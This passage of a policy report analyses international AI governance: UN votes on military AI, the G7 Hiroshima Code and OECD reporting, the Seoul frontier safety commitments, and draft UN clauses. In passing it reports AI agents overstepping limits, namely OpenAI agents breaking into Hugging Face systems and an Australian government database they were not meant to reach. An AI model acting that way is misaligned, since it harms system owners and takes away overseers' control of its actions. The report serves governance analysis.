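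In 2025 the hosts proposed a second text, which mainly added a three-day informal meeting in Geneva, open to all states. The Dutch delegate said the sponsors favoured a gradual approach and did "not presume a fixed endpoint" (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting*, 2025). The UN secretariat put the extra cost at about $78,000. The United States and Russia both opposed even this small step.

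### Why Washington and Moscow voted together

The American delegate said the administration would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". The delegate argued that the resolution risked leading to centralised control over the technology and over American forces, and said the United States would welcome talks on the subject outside the UN. The delegate also rejected the references to human rights law. Deleting a few words would have met that objection to the content, but not the objection to the UN as the forum.

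The United States, which had written the declaration on responsible military AI, voted against a resolution calling for a UN meeting on the subject. It had voted for a similar resolution a year earlier, as Klare (2025) notes in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The text had changed somewhat since then, but the larger change was that a new administration had taken office in Washington.

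Russia's reasons were almost the reverse. Its delegate was content for the UN to discuss military AI, and suggested the UN Disarmament Commission as a cheaper place to do it, but objected to the draft's authorship. Russia said the draft promoted "an exclusively Western approach" based on the notion of responsible use, which international humanitarian law does not contain. It also complained that two paragraphs advanced formats that were not inclusive, especially the summits.

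Other delegations shared part of this complaint. Iran, which abstained, called the notion of responsible application ambiguous and selective. Mexico voted for the resolution but objected that the sponsors had decided what "responsible" meant before member states had agreed on it. It also thought one paragraph treated talks among small groups of like-minded countries as inclusive multilateral exchanges. Mexico and Egypt, another supporter, wanted clearer language on human control. Some governments that wanted a stronger text therefore objected to the club's wording, as did some that wanted no text at all.

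The irritation lost the sponsors few votes. Unhappy delegations obtained separate votes on 14 paragraphs, but the committee kept them all, and no more than four states voted against any of them. No state voted against the two paragraphs that Russia had singled out for promoting the summits, though ten abstained on one and seven on the other. Human rights law led more states to abstain, with twelve doing so on the main operative paragraph. India, for example, voted for the resolution as a whole but does not accept that human rights law creates obligations in armed conflict. A sponsor can thus mention a club in an Assembly text and keep the majority if the text requires little. It is doubtful that such a text could pass by consensus, since Russia would have objected to this one.

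The committee's vote on the whole text was 163 to 5 with 5 abstentions according to the automatic transcript, but 166 to 5 according to Klare. The full Assembly adopted the text in December 2025 as resolution 80/58. On the same day, the Assembly voted on two related texts that did not come from the summits, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

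| Resolution | For | Against | Abstaining | Permanent members against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI, December 2024 | 159 | 2 | 5 | Russia |
| Military AI, December 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | Russia, United States |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Russia, United States |
| AI in nuclear command systems, December 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | France, Russia, United Kingdom, United States |

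Support for the military AI text did not fall when the United States turned against it. It appeared to rise, though some of the increase may only reflect how many delegations were present. Only Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voted against it, and no other G7 member abstained. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to bring a frontier safety text to the Assembly without American support.

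The nuclear text drew less support than the other two. In it, the Assembly "demanded" that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems that include AI. Britain and France were among the states that voted against it, and 44 states abstained. The text had a more sensitive subject and used a stronger verb, and the vote can't show how much each of these reduced support. Still, the result suggests that the other two texts won very large majorities partly because they required so little.

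### What the majorities could not do

The Geneva meeting, held from 15 to 17 June 2026, was the first of its kind under UN auspices. The United States did not attend. Participants discussed measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that Russia firmly opposed anything binding and that participants agreed on little except that more consultations would be useful. The South Korean ambassador proposed that states use the following months to consider what the Assembly might do next.

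The same limit is clearer with autonomous weapons, because the Assembly has a bigger ambition there. Its 2025 resolution called on members of a conventional weapons treaty to finish drafting the elements of a new instrument, with a view to future negotiations. China abstained. Support has held up since. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a ban, reported 156 votes for the text in the First Committee in 2025, and in October 2026 it counted 163 states in favour of that year's resolution.

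However, the treaty's members work by consensus, and their November 2026 talks in Geneva ended with an agreement to keep talking. Opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, had watered down the text and left open whether any future measures would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). A few objections were enough to block stronger terms despite more than 160 votes in the General Assembly. A sponsor who wins an Assembly vote on frontier AI and then sends the subject to a consensus body for detailed work would run into the same problem.

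The United States still supports some UN work on the subject. In the summer of 2026 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research set up a centre on AI, peace and security with money from all five major nuclear powers, including the United States, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). The United States may have been willing to contribute because paying for research does not commit it to any rule. The institute is also consulting defence companies and software developers on voluntary guidelines for responsible industry behaviour. If it finishes them, governments will have a text for companies that began inside the UN, so Russia could not dismiss it as the work of a Western summit.

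### A resolution without its sponsor

The United States sponsored Resolution 78/265 but now rejects global governance of AI. It cannot withdraw the resolution because the Assembly has already adopted it. It could distance itself from the text or persuade a majority to adopt a different one. Until a majority does, the resolution stands and any member can quote it.

Russia appears to have reused language from the American resolution. The draft on AI governance that it steered through the Second Committee in November 2026 says that human rights must be respected, protected and promoted throughout an AI system's life cycle, according to a passage quoted by Kommersant. That sentence is almost the same as paragraph 5 of the American resolution. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored the draft, and Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, presented it as a choice for countries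 that want a digital future free from the dictates of certain states and corporations.

The governments that had first promoted the borrowed sentence still objected to the draft. The United States complained that the draft favoured particular technologies, and Ireland, speaking for the EU, said it was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural, according to EconoTimes. None of these objections concerned human rights. Wording that states have accepted before, which diplomats call "agreed language", is awkward to refuse. American negotiators created some in 2024, and two years later Russia could use it in a text that the United States opposed.

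## The G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct

An American official traced both General Assembly resolution 78/265, adopted in 2024, and the G7's Hiroshima Code to the promises that companies made to the White House in 2023. The Code includes much more of the content of those promises than the resolution does. It mentions independent testers, the protection of model weights, biological weapons and self-replicating models, none of which appear in the resolution. A government that wanted a more precise safety text than the resolution could therefore start from the Code.

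The G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process at its summit in Japan in May 2023 and issued the Code that October. In the accompanying G7 (2023) statement, the leaders said that they "welcome" the Code, and they later endorsed the wider package that contains it. An Assembly resolution that endorsed the Code would use a stronger verb than the leaders did when they published it.

### What developers agree to do

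The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* gives voluntary guidance to organizations that develop "the most advanced AI systems", including foundation models, which are large models that other people adapt for many purposes. The organizations may be companies, universities, public bodies or civil society groups. The G7 set no threshold for "most advanced", in computing power or anything else, so each organization decides whether the Code applies to it. The G7 meant organizations to follow the Code while governments worked on more lasting rules. The only "must" in the text applies to states, which must keep their obligations under human rights law.

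In shortened form, the 11 actions are:

1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks before and after release, with both internal and independent external testing.
2. Watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release.
3. Publish the capabilities, limits and appropriate uses of each significant new model.
4. Share information on risks and incidents with other developers, governments, civil society and academia.
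5. Adopt and disclose policies for governance and risk management.
6. Protect models, including their weights, against hackers, intruders and disloyal staff.
7. Help users recognise AI-generated content, for example by watermarking it.
8. Prioritise research on safety and on reducing risks.
9. Prioritise systems that address problems such as climate change, health and education.
10. Help to develop international technical standards and use them.
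11. Manage the quality of data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

Action 1 addresses severe risks most directly. Developers who adopt the Code commit to pay attention, "as appropriate", to whether a model makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons easier to develop, and whether it can find and exploit software flaws, interfere with critical infrastructure, copy itself or train other models. The list also includes a chain reaction that could affect a whole city, along with more everyday problems such as bias and loss of privacy. Actions 2, 4 and 6 are also relevant to severe risks, partly because a developer that hears of another's accident can check its own systems. Actions 3 and 5 give outsiders something to examine. The other five have much less to do with catastrophe, though some of the research under action 8 could help.

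The Code does not define when a risk is too high. Developers should not build or deploy systems in ways that pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", but each developer judges which risks are substantial. The Code does not tie particular safeguards to levels of capability or require developers to stop because of a test result. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to set such limits for themselves. Under the Code, two developers could reach opposite decisions about releasing the same model, and both could plausibly say that they had followed it.

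The G7 also wrote its political values into the Code in four places. Under the Code, developers should respect democracy, avoid building systems in ways that undermine democratic values, treat threats to those values as a risk to watch for, and prioritise research on upholding them. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, by Habuka and Socol de la Osa, presents the package as the work of "the democratic leaders of the G7". That description is accurate, but it would not help a diplomat trying to win support for the Code from 193 governments. The human rights language is less of a problem, since China and Russia both accepted much of it in resolution 78/265.

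### How the reporting works

The G7 promised in the Code to develop ways of monitoring it, and in March 2024 its ministers gave that job to the OECD. The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer with 20 organizations from 10 countries, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*. It launched the questionnaire in February 2025. The first version had 39 questions in seven sections. Organizations answered in their own words, at any length, and the OECD published the answers in full.

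Under the OECD's rules for that version, an organization had to answer every question, attest that its answers were accurate and report again at least once every 12 months. The secretariat checked that the organization came from an eligible country, had answered every question and had provided working links, but not whether the answers were true. Organizations that completed the process appeared under a "HAIP Brand" (for Hiroshima AI Process), but the OECD stated that this was not an endorsement of their practices or a certification that they complied with the Code.

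The OECD could delist an organization whose conduct did not match its report, which is the closest thing the system has to a sanction. But somebody else, such as a journalist, a regulator or a former employee, would first have to discover the mismatch.

The eligibility rule is an obstacle to universalization. An organization must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that has adhered to the OECD's recommendation on AI. To join the partnership, a country must adhere to the same recommendation and show that its work on AI is grounded in human rights, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* still limited participation by country. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, counted 13 countries whose governments support the Hiroshima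 process but whose companies could not report, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, though three of the 13 might qualify through the EU. Chinese developers probably could not report either, since China is not an OECD member and is not known to have met either of the other conditions. If the General Assembly invited every developer to fill in the OECD's questionnaire, the OECD would not accept responses from many of them.

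### What the first reports contained

The OECD analysed the first 20 reports in September 2025. According to its summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, and the larger technology firms had more advanced ways of evaluating risks. Most organizations told users when AI was involved, but only some of the larger ones were trying out watermarks or similar tools. Several participants found that writing the report had improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams. They strongly objected to ranking the reports, which they thought would penalise honesty. These findings are all based on the organizations' own accounts.

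Bogen and colleagues reviewed 24 reports, ranging from 9 to 60 pages, and were more critical. Thirteen organizations described practices across the whole company, ten mixed these with details of specific models, and one focused on its models, so readers could not easily compare the reports. Organizations described their red-teaming but rarely gave error rates or test scores, and most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. Some of the developers under the most public scrutiny gave less detail than they could have, and linked to documents on their own websites that they can later change. Bogen and colleagues work mainly at two Washington research organizations, the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all submitted reports and donate to Brookings, which if anything makes the criticism more credible.

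A reader would therefore learn little from these reports about whether a particular model is safe. They are better evidence that a developer has people and procedures for assessing safety. That has some value, particularly for a customer choosing a supplier, but it falls far short of showing that developers keep to the Code.

### Who has reported

By 4 May 2026, 25 organizations had published reports, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by CAIDP, an advocacy group that takes part in the process. All 25 dated from 2025. The OECD launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire on 28 May, and its list shows another 35 reports by the end of November.

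| Reports published | 2025 | 2026, to the end of November |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Other countries | 9 | 10 |
| Total | 25 | 35 |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the Canadian developer Cohere reported in 2026. Google reported in 2025 and appears to have done so again in 2026. Neither Meta, Elon Musk's xAI nor any Chinese developer has reported in either year. According to the OECD (2026), more than 50 organizations, including Amazon and the French developer Mistral, had pledged to use version 2.0 when it came out. Amazon and Mistral had not published 2026 reports by the end of November, and Amazon's only report is now more than a year old. Anthropic reported without being on the list of pledges, so the list does not reliably predict who will report.

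No organization based in Britain or Italy has reported, although both countries are in the G7 and their governments helped write the Code. Infosys, an Indian technology company, is the only organization from a large developing country to report, and none from Africa or Latin America has done so.

France went from no reports to ten in the year it held the G7 presidency and the OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris. Reports seem to come in where a government takes an interest and asks for them. If so, the numbers could easily fall again, especially as the United States is due to take over the presidency in 2027.

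The OECD has not yet published its next full review. It originally planned to use reports that arrived by 1 September 2026, but according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, published on 23 November, it will now include those that arrive by 15 January 2027. Its staff have meanwhile published early findings from the 31 reports that organizations submitted between June and September. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* says that 26 of the 31 organizations build or deploy AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Twenty of those 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents. Only eight described assessments that covered the tools, data and other systems an agent could reach, as well as the model itself. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July did their damage by getting into systems they were not supposed to reach, so the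 wider assessments matter most for such cases.

### The turn towards small firms

The OECD redesigned the questionnaire mainly to bring in smaller organizations, and announced that the changes would extend the framework "beyond large model developers". Several questions now combine checkboxes with space for an explanation, which makes the answers easier to compare. The questionnaire also has separate questions for organizations that develop models, build applications on them or only use them.

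Nineteen organizations reported for the first time in 2026, including the Paris transport operator RATP, the freelance marketplace Malt and the legal research company Jus Mundi. Cohere is the only one of the 19 known mainly for building large general-purpose models. Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea has reported in both years. Readers cannot learn from a school's report whether a new model would help somebody make a biological weapon, though the school may well benefit from thinking carefully about how it uses AI.

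There are good reasons to include small firms in the code. A company that uses a model every day may notice misuse before the developer does, and it needs information from the developer to manage its own risks. A broader code would also help at the UN, because every member state has organizations that use AI, so even governments without a frontier developer would have something to implement at home.

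But the wider participation has added very little for frontier AI. The large developers that report are almost the same as in 2025, except that Cohere has joined and Amazon is absent. A diplomat could truthfully tell the Assembly that organizations had published 60 reports under the Code, but most of the audience would probably assume that these came from 60 developers of advanced AI. The OECD has separate questions for model developers, so it can still ask more of them than of a school. Whether the Code keeps its original purpose depends on how demanding those questions are and on whether the next review analyses the frontier developers' answers separately.

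### The Friends Group

Japan set up the Friends Group in May 2024 for governments that support "the spirit" of the Hiroshima process. Bogen and colleagues counted 57 countries and one region in their January 2026 study. By March there were 66 countries and regions, along with 38 partner organizations, according to the group's Action Plan (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026). *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2025) lists the United States, the United Arab Emirates and Viet Nam, but not Russia. There is no sign that China has joined.

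Members do not have to apply the Code or make their companies report. The group held its second in-person meeting in Tokyo in March 2026. Thirty-four of the 66 members took part, nine of them at ministerial level. Brazil attended as an observer, according to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026) by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

That meeting produced the Action Plan 2026, a collection of voluntary projects. The OECD, Japan and Thailand plan to run workshops on the OECD's principles and the questionnaire, Singapore and Japan are comparing the Code with Southeast Asian guidance, and the World Bank and Japan are offering courses for members. Anthropic's contribution includes reporting through the OECD on how it carries out its own safety policy. Of the 20 participants that describe projects in the plan's annex, only SaferAI, a European nonprofit, has one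 devoted mainly to severe risks, a workshop on modelling large-scale risks from frontier AI. Most of the other projects are training, seminars and websites.

The UN Development Programme is one of the partners, so a UN agency already works with the group. But the Action Plan includes no step towards the General Assembly. Members say only that they will share the plan "in the coming international discussions".

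### Three paragraphs the Assembly could adopt

Suppose that Japan, or another member of the group, did want the Assembly to recognise the Code. The three paragraphs below are invented, to show how much depends on the wording. In the mildest, the Assembly would only take note of the Code:

> *Takes note of* the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems;

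Russia would probably complain about a G7 text and might ask for a separate vote on the paragraph. It would probably lose that vote, since no state voted against the paragraphs on the summits in the 2025 resolution on military AI. The United States would have little reason to single out a sentence that only records the existence of a document it helped write, though it might oppose the resolution as a whole. The mention would change nothing for developers, but diplomats could cite it when drafting the next resolution.

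A stronger paragraph would approve the Code and ask governments to promote it:

> *Endorses* the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems, and *encourages* Member States to promote its application by organizations under their jurisdiction, in accordance with national law;

China and Russia would now have much more to object to, because they would be approving the G7's own text, including its references to democratic values. Many developing countries would also ask what they were getting in return. Action 9 mentions the UN's development goals and digital literacy, but the Code offers no money, computing power or technology. A developer in San Francisco or Paris would have no new legal duty, although a legislator or public buyer could cite the Code as a UN-approved standard. A developer in Abu Dhabi that wanted to show it was following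 the Code might still be unable to report to the OECD.

The most ambitious paragraph would print the Code in the resolution and add regular reporting:

> *Decides* to annex the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems to the present resolution; *invites* organizations developing such systems to report publicly each year on their application of it; *invites* Member States to inform the Secretary-General which organizations under their jurisdiction have reported; and *requests* the Secretary-General to submit a summary to the General Assembly every two years;

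The United States would object most strongly to this version, because UN officials would gather information about American companies. China would have to declare which of its developers had reported, which might be awkward, although it told the Security Council that technology companies should accept public oversight. Russia could argue that companies have no place in a process that should be intergovernmental. Some G7 governments might also hesitate, because the G7 described the Code as a "living document" and the annexed copy would not include its revisions. The sponsors could add "as updated from time to time", but few governments would approve in advance whatever the G7 might write later.

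OpenAI and Anthropic would have little extra work if the UN accepted the reports they already send to the OECD. Developers that do not report would be more affected, because their absence would appear in a UN document under their own government's name, and they would have to explain it to more people than the few who read the OECD's website. They could still refuse, and the UN would not know whether the other developers' answers were true unless the sponsors also provided for someone to check them. Even so, this is the only one of the three paragraphs that puts any pressure on developers not already taking part.

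### How firm the objections are

The Code's language about values may be less of an obstacle than it first appears. Viet Nam and Laos are one-party states, and both joined the Friends Group. They endorsed the spirit of the process, not every sentence of the Code, so their membership doesn't prove that they would endorse the Code at the UN. But it suggests that governments which are not liberal democracies can accept the G7's wording when doing so requires little of them. For China and Russia, the more serious problem is probably that the G7 wrote the Code.

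Sponsors could meet both objections by negotiating a new text based on the Code's main provisions. They could replace "democratic values" with human rights wording from resolution 78/265, keep the actions on testing, incidents and security, and offer developing countries help carrying them out. The result would no longer carry the G7's name. Negotiations would also give every other delegation a chance to remove the list of weapons risks, which is one of the best reasons for starting from the Code.

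Neither change would address the American objection to using the UN as the forum. Washington might now dislike some of the content too, because the Code's references to diversity, disinformation and the climate crisis fit poorly with the complaint about cultural agendas in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. The United States was still on the Friends Group's list three months after that plan came out, most likely because membership is voluntary and gives nobody a vote over American policy. American diplomats could even argue at the UN that the group makes Assembly action unnecessary.

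There is little sign that the G7's leaders would try to bring the Code to the United Nations. Li (2026) reports in *G7 AI talks reveal trust gap behind US model power* that AI companies came to the leaders' summit in France in June 2026 saying that frontier AI needs global rules, at a time when American strategic interests were increasingly shaping those rules. The texts the leaders issued there did not mention the Hiroshima process. Ministers and officials are still pursuing it, and the OECD had launched version 2.0 alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers only weeks earlier. But only leaders could overcome the objections of a permanent member of the Security Council, particularly one that belongs to the G7.

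### A vote or a larger group

The Friends Group consists of 65 states, about a third of the UN's membership, and the EU, which has no vote in the Assembly. If all 65 states had voted for a resolution at the committee meeting that approved Russia's draft in November 2026, they would have been four votes short of a majority. The sponsors could probably find four more votes for a mild text, but they could not count on all 65, since joining a group that runs workshops is a much smaller step than voting against the wishes of China or the United States.

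Letting the group grow has advantages over an Assembly vote. The Code stays exactly as the G7 wrote it, the G7 can revise it without asking 193 governments, and the United States has so far stayed in. The group is also still growing, and in March 2026 it had eight more members than Bogen and colleagues had counted. But governments join one at a time and promise very little, and China and Russia apparently remain outside. If China voted against the text, a majority vote in the Assembly would not bring in Chinese developers either, but it would make the Code somewhat harder for China to dismiss as the view of seven rich countries.

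Without waiting for either, the OECD could take the more useful step of accepting reports from any developer of advanced AI, wherever it is based. This would go further than Bogen and colleagues' recommendation to open the questionnaire to organizations from every Friends Group country. Since the OECD certifies nobody, a report from a developer in Shanghai would carry no more official approval than one from a developer in San Francisco. Chinese developers might well decline to take part, but they could no longer say that the rules kept them out. If some did report, a sponsor at the UN would have a much better answer to the complaint that the Code belongs to the G7.

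## Company commitments made at AI summits, and how they could bind states

In the Seoul commitments, companies promised to decide when a model is too dangerous to release, which the Hiroshima Code does not require. Britain and South Korea announced the commitments on 21 May 2024, at a summit they co-hosted. Nine of the 16 signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The other seven were Cohere of Canada, Mistral of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, Zhipu of China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. By February 2025, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) listed four more signatories: Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI.

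The companies that signed come from a more varied set of countries than the G7, which should help at the UN. But Zhipu signed for itself, not for the Chinese government, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba signed.

### The promise to stop

Each company agreed to assess how its most capable models could cause severe harm, before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. It would then set thresholds, the levels of risk it would consider intolerable unless it could reduce them. One threshold might be the point at which a model gives someone with basic biology training real help in making a weapon. The company would explain which safeguards it would add as a model approached a threshold, such as blocking certain answers or guarding the weights more tightly. If no safeguards could keep the risk below the threshold, the company promised not to develop or deploy the model. It agreed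 to publish all this in a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

The idea came partly from the UK government, whose 2023 paper *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* set out nine practices for developers. One was "responsible capability scaling", under which a company specifies its risk thresholds in advance and commits to particular safeguards at each one.

The promise is weak because the company sets the threshold, runs the tests and judges whether the safeguards are good enough. Governments act only as advisers, "as appropriate". Ministers tried to narrow that discretion at the same summit, where 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Shared thresholds would have given outsiders a common measure, but the companies and governments that met in Paris in November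 2026 still did not agree on any.

### How well companies keep voluntary promises

At the earlier Bletchley summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given Britain's safety institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

The most systematic evidence concerns the commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. It split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company scored a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what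 it promised.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large developers, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Scores were by far the lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may be less than what they did. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company has good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. Some of the companies with no points for protecting weights also build few models, so that promise hardly applied to them. A high score doesn't prove that the commitments changed a company's behaviour, because it may have been doing the same things before it signed. The safest conclusion is that outsiders could confirm only about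 half of what the companies had promised. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the design of the commitments, which included no way to monitor them. They recommend that future commitments be precise, fit the kind of company that signs, and require public evidence, such as a report after six months.

The Seoul commitments did produce safety frameworks that outsiders can examine. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses those of twelve developers, all of them signatories. If no other signatory had published one, 12 of the 20 had kept the simplest part of their promise, publishing a framework, ten months after the deadline. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 also counted 12 companies that had published or updated a framework during 2025. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found no public framework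 for at least three of the developers it reviewed. Counts from 2026 are weaker evidence of voluntary compliance, since California law has required the largest developers to publish a framework since January 2026.

The quality of the frameworks is a bigger problem than their number. The median score in the assessment of twelve was about 18%, and a company that matched the best of its peers on every point would still have scored only 54%. The assessors found many commitments too vague to predict what a company would do or to check afterwards whether it had done it. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes the same kind of document as setting "clear thresholds" at which a company may pause a model. Both descriptions could be right if the thresholds are clear to the engineers who test against them but not to outsiders, in which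 case only the company could enforce them.

Companies can also change their frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, notes that developers may update their policies as they learn more about the risks. That is sensible, but some changes have had more to do with competition or delay:

- xAI published a draft in February 2025, said that it would finish the framework within three months, and took until August.
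- In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself room to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones.
- In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did.

The OpenAI and Anthropic changes show the limits of promises that companies make individually. A company that stops bears all the losses, and the world may be little safer if its rivals carry on. This is a reason for governments to apply a rule to all developers, since a company could then stop without losing its market to a competitor.

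### Turning a promise into a duty

A UN version of the Seoul commitments would have to tell governments, not OpenAI or Zhipu, what to do, and it could ask almost nothing of them or quite a lot. The invented clauses below all start from the promise to stop. The mildest is a recommendation:

> *Encourages* Member States to invite developers of the most capable AI models under their jurisdiction to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they cannot keep below those thresholds;

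This clause would only encourage governments and invite developers to act, so a government could do nothing, or a developer could release a dangerous model, without breaching a legal obligation under it. Very few governments would have anything to do anyway. The 20 Seoul signatories have their headquarters in six countries (the United States, China, Canada, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates), and Britain is a seventh relevant country because much of Google DeepMind is in London. The other 186 UN members could vote for the clause without having to do anything themselves, so a large majority would be easy to win and would be little guide to what developers were going to do.

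A due diligence duty is firmer. It requires a state to take reasonable steps to control the conduct of those under its jurisdiction, without guaranteeing the result:

> *Affirms* that each State must take all reasonable steps to ensure that developers under its jurisdiction do not develop or deploy AI models whose risks to other States those developers cannot keep within tolerable limits;

International courts already apply duties of this kind to pollution that crosses borders. In *Pulp Mills* (Argentina v. Uruguay), the International Court of Justice held in 2010 that a state must adopt appropriate rules and show "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement". A state breaches this duty if it fails to do what a government with the same knowledge and resources could reasonably have done, so an accident alone does not put it in breach.

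To hold the United States responsible for the OpenAI agent that got into an Australian government database, Australia would have to show that the US government knew, or should have known, that such agents could escape, and that it failed to take reasonable precautions. The United States could point to its June 2026 order on testing before release. Australia could reply that the order left testing to the companies' discretion. No court would be likely to hear the case, because the United States, like China, does not accept the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice.

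This duty would call for action by more governments than the recommendation would. A state with no developer of its own might still host the data centre where a foreign company trains or runs a model, and would need to know roughly what was happening there. The duty would require less of a poor country than of a rich one, because courts take a state's capacity into account.

The General Assembly cannot create such a duty, but it can affirm that an existing one covers AI, and votes in favour make that claim harder for states to deny. Computer security offers a partial precedent. In 2015 experts from 20 governments agreed, as a voluntary norm, that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber operations. The Assembly then called on all members, without a vote, to be guided by the experts' report. The group that wrote the report was small, but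 the UN had set it up, and it included the United States, China and Russia.

The third form is a binding duty to legislate:

> All States *shall*, within 18 months, adopt and enforce laws that require developers of the most capable AI models to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and that prohibit them from developing or deploying any model whose risks they cannot keep below those thresholds;

Breaches of this clause would be the easiest to identify. A state would be in breach if it had no law after 18 months, or never enforced the one it had. But imposing the duty would require a treaty or a Security Council decision.

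All 193 members would have to pass a law, including those where nobody is likely to train a frontier model for many years. Much of that work would have no practical effect, and it would take small justice ministries away from other tasks. But developers could not avoid regulation by moving to a country without any. Drafters could reduce the burden by requiring the law only once a company plans a large training run in the country. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes national rules of this kind, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the calculations a computer performs in training a model. A company would notify its government before a run of that size, and later the government might have to approve it. An international agency would check that each country's system worked. Belfield estimates that governments would have to watch only five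 to ten companies, but concedes that the plan becomes much less attractive if better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with less computing power.

None of the three clauses sets the level of the threshold. If a government only has to ensure that developers set a threshold, a developer can set it so high that it has no effect. A government can correct this by reviewing the thresholds itself. Alternatively, states can agree on common thresholds, as 27 of them said in Seoul they would.

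### Where the promise is already law

Legislators in Europe and the United States have already written versions of the companies' promise into law. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the code of practice published in July 2025 sets out a way to do so. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that declines, as Meta did, must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. California adopted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law.

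| | EU code of practice, with the AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | Due in January 2027 |
| Safety framework | Required, and sent to the EU's AI Office | Required, and published | Required, and published |
| Who sets the risk thresholds | The developer, under the AI Office's supervision | The developer | The developer |
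| Must the developer stop? | Yes, if it cannot make the risks acceptable | Only if its own framework says so | Only if its own framework says so |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

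The EU's version is closest to the Seoul promise. A signatory goes ahead with a model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable, and officials can question that judgment. California's approach is lighter. A large developer must write a framework, publish it and comply with it. The state lists the subjects the framework must cover but leaves the rest of its content to the developer. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version with its reasons within 30 days, which addresses the problem of unexplained changes.

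It also gives companies a reason to be vague, because they are less likely to break a vague promise. New York's legislature originally wanted to go further and ban the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban was dropped in negotiations with the governor, so even in one American state, the promise to stop was the hardest part to turn into law.

Plaintiffs have begun to use these laws. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that a class action over the Hugging Face break-in cites the Californian act to argue that OpenAI cannot use its agents' autonomy as an excuse. A court may reject this argument, but nobody could have brought it under the Seoul commitments, which gave third parties no rights.

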